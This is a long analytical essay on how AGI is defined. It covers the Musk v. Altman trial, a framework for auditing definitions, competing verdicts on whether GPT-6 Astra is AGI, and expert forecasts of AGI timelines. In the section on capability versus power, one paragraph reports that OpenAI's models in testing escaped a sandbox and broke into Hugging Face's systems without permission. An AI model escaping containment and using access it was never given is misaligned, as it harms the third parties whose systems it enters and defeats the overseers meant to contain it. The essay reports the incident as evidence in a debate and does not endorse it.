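A court might have defined AGI. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. In a May 2023 text message listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". His first lawsuit, filed in a California state court in February 2024, asked the judge to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Musk withdrew that suit before the court ruled, then filed a new one in federal court in August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

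AGI came up throughout the federal case, but the claims did not depend on how it was defined. Musk testified that OpenAI's founders had discussed a for-profit arm that would cease to exist once they had "figured out" AGI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Quartz (2026) lists four claims that went to trial: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. To decide these, the court had to determine what OpenAI had promised and whether it had broken the promise, not whether any model was AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information.

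The lawyers and the judge used the term loosely. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This leaves out autonomy and economically valuable work, so read literally it covers a chess program. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell to testify that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks. The judge did not define AGI in the order and once called it "artificial generative intelligence".

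In May 2026 the advisory jury in Musk's lawsuit took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, but its verdict did not settle what AGI means. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued Musk had supported plans for a for-profit arm and then sued too late, and that Musk said he would appeal.

### Auditing the definition and the judge

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a method for examining both a definition of AGI and the people in charge of it, called the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

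1. *Testability.* Could competent people run a test and agree on the result?
2. *Generality.* Does the definition require breadth across fields fixed in advance, or success at tasks the system was not prepared for?
3. *Autonomy.* Does it specify whether the system must act on its own? Either answer earns a high rating if it is precise, and silence earns a low one.
4. *Comparison.* Does it specify the standard, such as which humans the system must match?
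5. *Stability.* Would the same rule give comparable results in later years?

Aguilera Briones rated one example of each of the five families of definition.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
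| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency at learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework gives no total because a total would hide where a definition is weak. The Charter's row applies to the Microsoft contract, which used the Charter's wording. The Charter is rated "partial" on every criterion, so a judge would have had to fill a gap on each one. No definition rates high on stability. Chollet's is marked down because ARC Prize replaced its first set of puzzles with a harder one, so nobody can directly compare scores on the two.

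These ratings are the weaker half of the framework. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a second person would reach the same ratings. *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's definition both rate high on testability, but another scorer could reasonably call them "partial", because results under the first depend on which questions the tester picks and results under the second depend on the harness.

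The ratings also rest on the assumption that a definition is meant to settle public claims. A safety team might prefer a definition that sometimes raises a false alarm, and Aguilera Briones accepts that such a team would weigh the criteria differently.

The other half of the framework is an audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who outside can check or challenge it, and who can change the rules. It produces a record instead of a rating. Outsiders can check the entries against contracts and announcements, so it depends less on one person's judgment. Applied to the panel of October 2025, it gives:

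| Audit question | Microsoft and OpenAI's panel |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | The two companies |
| Who benefited? | OpenAI from a yes, Microsoft from a no |
| Who certified AGI? | OpenAI declared it, then the panel had to verify it |
| Who outside could check or challenge the verdict? | The panel was the outside check, and the companies announced no appeal |
| Who could change the rules? | The two companies, by agreement |

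The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone. The companies' opposed interests could also have helped, since each had a reason to expose weak evidence from the other. Commercial arbitration often balances such interests by having each side choose one arbitrator and adding a neutral chair. The companies did not disclose the panel's members, so it is unknown whether it would have had a similar balance.

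Certification had a different weakness, because it began only when OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, perhaps to avoid new regulation, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

Opposed interests also protect only the two parties. Aguilera Briones objects that the public could neither read the whole agreement nor appeal. Microsoft and OpenAI were free to bargain the test away, and within six months they had agreed that OpenAI's payments would no longer depend on it. That is normal for a private contract, but it means the panel's verdict would have been poor grounds for anyone else to conclude that AGI had arrived. (Laws that use a trigger need different safeguards.)

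### What a workable clause would name

Insurers have faced a similar problem with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes how vague early agreements led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Since then, the bonds have increasingly used triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed. But a storm can destroy a town without hitting the wind gauge, and an AI test can likewise miss an important ability. Two companies may reasonably accept that risk in return for a clear answer.

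A clause that still used AGI as its trigger would have to name:

- the tasks, the weight of each and the share that the system must pass
- the people whose work sets the standard, and the tools they may use
- the exact system under test, with its software, time limit and maximum cost
- who may demand a test, which should include the side that would lose from a yes
- who chooses and pays the judges, and what access they get to unreleased models
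- a deadline for the verdict, and who holds the disputed money until then
- how to appeal, and who may replace a test that has become too easy
- a date on which the rights end even if nobody has declared AGI

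## Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra, and whether to keep the word

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on AGI when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so its president, Greg Brockman, could use the word without contractual consequences. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

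Brockman was also vague about which model reached AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

His colleagues gave different answers. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there.

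Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter, writing on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have 400,000 more. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, though this doesn't make the claim false. TechSpot (2026) noted that this was Huang's second declaration of the year. The first had set off a debate in March, when Fortune (2026) recalled that GPT-5 had scored only 57% under *A Definition of AGI*.

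### The replies

ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar game, and Astra proved it wrong. ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated by the shorthand that Astra invented to keep track of the games. But he did not accept the games as proof of AGI, because nobody knew how well this skill would carry over to open-ended tasks. He was much harsher about Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

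Musser interviewed three researchers who reached different verdicts because they apply different standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world. People with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, but he sees no such clear separation between language and other abilities in language models. This is a good argument for calling the models general, but it doesn't establish how well they must perform any task.

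Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how the models learn. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would reason better after reading far less. Astra fails that standard regardless of its capabilities, as does every human being.

Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Failing to exceed him doesn't rule out AGI, because a system that could do everything an experienced AI researcher can do would meet most definitions. But Goertzel didn't say that Astra could do everything he can.

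Long before Astra, others had claimed that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford said so in a 2023 essay, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Tyler Cowen made the same claim about o3 in April 2025, and other writers made similar claims in December 2025 and February 2026.

### What the evidence covers

Independent testers don't agree that Astra was even a large advance. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a general index, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1 (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Lee reports that Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166, followed by Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general ability should therefore be ready to say the same of Fable 5.1, and perhaps of Sol, which OpenAI did not present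 as the start of a new era.

Astra's reliability over long tasks matters more for several definitions. Huxiu reports that it can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the rate must be 80%. A 40-hour week contains about 34 stretches of 70 minutes. If each succeeded 80% of the time and any failure ruined the week's work, the model would finish about once in 2,000 attempts. In real projects a failure need not ruin everything, because a model can notice a mistake and go back. Ethan Mollick, who had early access, got Astra to work for days on a single project, and one result was a virtual Library of Alexandria where visitors can walk around and read the scrolls.

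The AGI Society compared Astra with many tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It could cite only earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Astra has scores on other tests, but they often don't establish whether it counts as AGI. OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but none of the main definitions gives a pass mark for it.

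Other models' work can also easily be mistaken for Astra's. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of moving fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proposed solution is evidence about what OpenAI has built, but only that last step is evidence about Astra. The Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, which might allow someone applying it to count both models together. Most other definitions apply to one system at a time, and outsiders cannot test the internal model.

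### The verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to Astra and, where testers have tried it, to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of abilities through language | Astra writes code, checks proofs and operates a computer | Met | Adding a minimum level of performance |
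| *Levels of AGI*: Emerging | At least an unskilled person's level at most cognitive tasks | The chatbots of 2023 already qualified | Met | Nothing likely |
| *Levels of AGI*: Competent | At least the median skilled adult's level at most cognitive tasks | Strong at mathematics and code, but no results on an agreed list | Undetermined | A published list of tasks, with results |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks for ten mental abilities | No published total, but Astra does not keep what it learns after a session | Not met | Full marks, plus a rule allowing added memory software |
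| ARC Prize | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | Near-perfect on one kind of game | Undetermined | Tests of many other skills, and a rule on whether training counts |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | No GDPval score, and no Epoch task done to an employee's standard | Undetermined | A representative sample of work, and a unit for "most" |
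| METR | Nearly all non-physical work automated to an expert's standard | The same Epoch results, and poor reliability over long tasks | Not met | Success at nearly everything in a broad sample, including projects lasting months |
| Profit test | The ability to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI expected no annual profit until 2029 | Undetermined | A profit forecast that both companies accept |
| Transformative AI | Change comparable to the industrial revolution | Modest effects on employment so far | Not met | Years of economic statistics |
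| Turing test | Judges cannot reliably pick out the human | Earlier GPT models passed, but there is no direct result for Astra | Undetermined | A trial with Astra |
| Shipper's always-on agent | It pays to keep an agent running continuously | One tester's projects lasting days | Undetermined | Usage figures, and a rule on how many users must benefit |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that could maintain itself without people | People still run the power stations and chip factories | Not met | Robots that can run the whole supply chain |

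Both "met" verdicts depend on a low bar that the models of 2023 had already cleared, so Astra's achievements make no difference to them. Forrester also used a low bar. It declared Astra AGI because the model met criteria Forrester had published in August 2025, which is fairer than inventing a test after seeing the result. But the first of the four stages in those criteria only requires software to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people would call narrow AI.

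More tests would settle some of the undetermined verdicts. A researcher could run Astra through a Turing test in a few weeks. For others, including the profit test and the Charter, someone would first have to fill gaps in the definition. The verdict under ARC Prize's definition depends on whether efficiency includes the enormous amount of text used to train a model. If it does, Bach's objection applies and Astra fails.

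The Charter and METR verdicts differ although they use the same evidence from Epoch. A model that could do 95% of office tasks would fail all five in a random sample about once in three million tries, so failing even a small test is very strong evidence against "nearly all". A model that could do 51% would fail all five about once in 35 tries. Epoch's tasks were not chosen at random, since they all came from one research organisation, and they may share difficulties. This leaves real doubt about whether the model can do most office tasks, but much less about whether it can do nearly all of them.

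The verdict on *A Definition of AGI* is the most open to challenge. Forrester found that Astra learned well within a session, but that "the learning dies with the run". A tester who allowed Astra to use note-saving software might give it marks for memory. Brockman takes this view, telling Stratechery that whether a model remembers things in its own weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, provided that the system adapts to its user.

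Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Such a failure would mean that Astra does not meet a definition of AGI that requires every human ability, though it could still meet one that requires most of them.

### Ten tasks for a bet

Marcus already had a more detailed test. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

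| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

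The rules address several questions that most definitions leave open. A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, rules on each task and can take months to decide. The system need not be identical for every task, but a collection of ten separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The bet excludes physical tasks so that it doesn't depend on progress in robotics.

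If the AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000. Those odds made sense for Brundage only if he thought success was at least 91% likely. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra has since come closest on the mathematical task, because it formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. But the judges would want success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and one proof from its own developer falls well short of that. Its results on ARC Prize's games are relevant to the video game task, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The internal model's proposed solution might interest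 the judges when they consider great discoveries, but Astra didn't produce it. The judges haven't ruled on any of this, so the verdict is undetermined.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and the scoring supports this objection. A system that did everything on the list except win the equivalent of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel would complete seven tasks and fail. Almost every person who has ever lived would also fail. Marcus and Brundage can reply that they offered the tasks as strong evidence of generality, not as a requirement for it. But then failing wouldn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence, so the bet is a poor answer to Brockman.

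### Whether a declaration changes anything

In their 2025 essay for AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that disputes of this kind hardly matter. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They say AGI has neither property, because no level of ability has special significance and new technology takes decades to spread. A company's declaration of AGI would therefore give businesses, developers and governments no reason to act. People could identify AGI only in retrospect, once they knew whether the system had transformed the economy.

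The declarations of September 2026 were a good test of the argument, and much of it held up. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that markets did not react to Huang's post and suggested watching real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates should rise. Investors had already known about the model for three days when Huang posted, so the lack of a reaction shows only that they learned nothing new from the word "AGI".

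There was no legal response either. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review of Astra was voluntary and did not amount to permission to release it, and that the European Union has no check before release. Brockman told reporters that if people looked back in a couple of years and asked when AGI was created, the answer would be "about this time".

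But when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, Microsoft could still have lost valuable rights if AGI had been declared, and this changed only because it and OpenAI rewrote their contract. Any institution can make AGI actionable by attaching a consequence to it.

Their claim that no level of ability has special significance has held up less well. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests after finding that it might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI then limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. This supports the view that AGI is the wrong trigger, since the company would have had to take the same steps whether or not anyone called the model AGI. It also shows that a more specific threshold can require action as soon as a model is ready, long before anyone knows its effect on the economy.

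Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish *capability*, which is what a system can do, from *power*, which depends on the access people give it. They argue that people can let capability grow and still withhold power. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had given them that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a stronger sandbox would have held, and Brockman's interviewer made a similar point by asking why OpenAI hadn't tested the one it had. But the incident shows that a capable enough model can gain some power by itself if people design its environment badly.

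It is too early to test the prediction that AI will take decades to spread, and the signs so far are mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be hiring. It also cites a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below expectations. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months.

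The claim about hindsight applies only to some definitions. Nobody can know on the day of release whether a model will prove transformative, but a tester can find out within weeks whether it matches the median skilled adult on a fixed list of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this result doesn't show the model's effect on the world, which is what they care about. That is a good reason not to treat a capability threshold as an economic forecast, but testers can still establish whether a model meets the threshold.

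Forrester draws the opposite practical conclusion, advising companies to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model" and ask whether their plans should change. The exercise might be useful, but a company would learn more by asking which of its tasks the model can now finish.

### Whether to keep the word

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that it is time to move on from the term "AGI", which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI could only filter spam or recognise postcodes, all of these ideas were far off and the term indicated a clear enough direction. Systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time if their abilities had then risen evenly, but progress was jagged, and today's systems meet some people's definitions while falling well short of others'. One person can now use "AGI" to mean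 o3 with tools while another means AI that could run civilisation alone, without either noticing the difference.

The table of verdicts supports her. Astra meets two definitions and fails four, and the rest are undetermined, so a listener who hears that Astra is AGI learns very little about it.

Toner thinks people mostly use "AGI" for two purposes. One is to say that AI still has a long way to go, and for that she suggests "superintelligence" or just "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". The other is to predict a sudden change in how the world works, and for that she recommends naming the development that would cause the change.

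| Toner's milestone | Why it would matter | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate | Whether people who only choose the goals are still doing research |
| AI as adaptable as humans | People might lose jobs on a huge scale and never get them back | Which humans, and how quickly they learn |
| Self-sufficient AI | It could do without people | How to check it while people are still around |
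| AI that is conscious or has moral status | People would have to treat it very differently | What would count as evidence |

The last column shows that these milestones have unclear cases too. "As adaptable as humans", like AGI, leaves open which humans to compare the AI with. The milestones are still an improvement on AGI because each comes with a reason for caring about it, which helps settle unclear cases. If the worry about adaptable AI is permanent job loss, the relevant humans are the workers who would have to retrain.

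Alex Hanna and Emily Bender reject the word for a more political reason. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call it a "vague signifier" that lets technology companies collect private and public money while avoiding accountability. Huang's post fits this description well, since he gave no definition and sells AI chips. Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. But companies would soon use a new word the same way. Hanna and Bender's essay opens with a January 2025 speech in which the investor Masayoshi Son promised AGI "very, very soon" and then moved on to artificial superintelligence. A reader of Toner's essay likewise complained that the meaning of superintelligence is already starting to shift.

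Google DeepMind has kept the word "AGI" but tried to make the question of what qualifies more precise. In March 2026 its researchers, including Shane Legg, divided cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, and proposed comparing AI with ordinary people on each. They also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests covered worst. According to Huxiu's summary, they judged current models better than most people at mathematics and recalling facts, but worse at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations. Users can learn more from a profile like this than from a yes-or-no answer about whether a model is AGI.

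Huxiu argues that AGI has not arrived, because people would have stopped arguing about it if it had. This would follow only if everyone were arguing about the same threshold. Agüera y Arcas and Bach use different ones, so they could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

There is still a case for keeping the word "AGI", even though its boundaries are vague. It gives the public a rough idea of what several companies are trying to build, and a rough idea is enough to choose a direction for research or to object to the whole effort. The word also connects today's arguments with more than twenty years of earlier work, and four separate milestones would not serve these purposes as well.

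Toner could accept all of this and answer that AI is now close enough to AGI for people to disagree about whether it has arrived, much as passengers in the foothills might disagree about whether they have reached the Alps. People can still use the term despite that disagreement, but if they bet on when AGI will arrive, they will have to specify what counts as arrival.

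## Writing a definition for a forecast

The definition of AGI can change a forecast of its arrival by decades. In October 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. They asked about the automation of all human work in two ways (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

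One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

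The 1,714 researchers who answered the question about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who answered the one about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. The date for occupations was much later in all three rounds of the survey. That order is strange, because if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
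|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

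In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add two possibilities. Respondents may not have considered physical work except when they thought about occupations, or they may have predicted adoption despite the instructions. The first fits poorly with the jobs respondents named as the last to be automated, which were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77).

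The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of each milestone. The others gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the same question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

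Grace and colleagues got 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reached 50%, so it is not the typical researcher's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

### Newer surveys

The dates forecast in 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, OpenAI disclosed an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of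 predicting world events, had underestimated it even more.

In July 2025, Grace wrote in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon". The journal version of her paper, published that October, covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. Its members take the task seriously: according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that

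- outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals, as they performed in 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation
- does so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. An expert who held exactly these views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s, so reporting the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

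Even this careful survey defines the event in two ways. A footnote in the same post describes it as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system at the 95th percentile in every occupation could meet the definition in the main text but not the footnote's.

The question is also about what the panel will say rather than what will be true. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the institute for confusing the two in an earlier round. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say "rapid" progress best described AI in 2030, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Expecting 23% of a jury to vote guilty is not the same as giving a 23% chance of conviction. The institute has since corrected its report.

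Two forecasts can also use the same abbreviation for different events. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes another survey, in which forecasters gave a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence". That term shares the abbreviation HLMI with Grace's "high-level machine intelligence", but it covers only cognitive tasks and doesn't require AI to be cheaper. The two surveys also asked different people at different times, so the definitions may explain only part of the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047.

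### What current forecasts predict

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis made forecasts in autumn 2026. Digg reported Legg's, and Kanchwala (2026) reported Hassabis's in *'It's Soon'*. The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published its own in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November | Minimal AGI (the cognitive tasks most people can do) | 65% before 2028 |
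| Hassabis, October | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

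Legg's forecast and the last one have the same deadline but very different thresholds. A system that beats top experts at virtually everything should also be able to do what most people can, so nobody should give the harder milestone a higher probability than the easier one. A project member who gives the harder milestone 65% must therefore be at least as optimistic as Legg about minimal AGI, while one who gives it 35% might agree with him exactly.

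Hassabis's range runs from October 2028 to October 2029. Kanchwala notes that Dario Amodei also said "two to three years", but he said it in January 2025 and was describing AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". Amodei's range ends in January 2028, before Hassabis's begins. Hassabis gave no probability, so if AGI arrives in 2031, it will be hard to say how wrong he was.

He has at least proposed a definite test, which is to train a system only on knowledge from before the end of 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a much higher standard than Legg's, since almost every physicist of the time would have failed. The test would also be hard to run fairly, because a few later textbooks in the training data could give away the answer.

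The AI Futures Project's milestones are more precise, but they depend on what a company would prefer if it had to choose, and no company has to reveal this. Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

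This changed their forecasts a lot. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records a similar change in April, when Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestones stayed the same, so these changes show that the forecasters had changed their minds about AI rather than about what a word means.

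Even a precise forecast can be ambiguous if it leaves an assumption unstated. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged this problem in its own forecasts. Its documents had implied that its dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. Its dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments pause AI development in 2027 and the milestones don't arrive, the forecast will remain untested.

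FutureSearch tried to make forecasts comparable by tracking several researchers under one definition of AGI, that it can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that applying this definition to some of the researchers is "a bit of a stretch". It is safer to keep the original definitions and check whether meeting one implies meeting another. For example, the panel's AGI has to beat only the 90th percentile of professionals, while the AI Futures Project's last milestone has to beat top experts. Yet the panel's median answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, while the project gives 35–65% before 2028.

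The panel added requirements about cost, commercial release and majority agreement, and its members answered before METR's estimate came out. But these differences could explain the gap only if they made the panel's forecast more than a decade later. Most of the gap probably reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the vagueness of "AGI" by asking when a single system will pass a list of tests. It has one question on "weakly general" AI and another, with harder tests, on general AI.

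| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, using text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
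| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people |

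In February 2026, the median forecast was about 2027 for weakly general AI and 2031 for general AI, according to *AGI Timelines* (2026). In 2020, the median for general AI was 2060. The February forecasts came before GPT-6 Astra and the other models released that autumn.

Either question could resolve (get its final answer) before the event people had in mind happens. None of the tests for weakly general AI involves running a project for three months or remembering a client's wishes for a year. GPT-5 passed a Turing test without being able to store long-term memories, and a developer could meet the question's criteria with a system that still couldn't store them.

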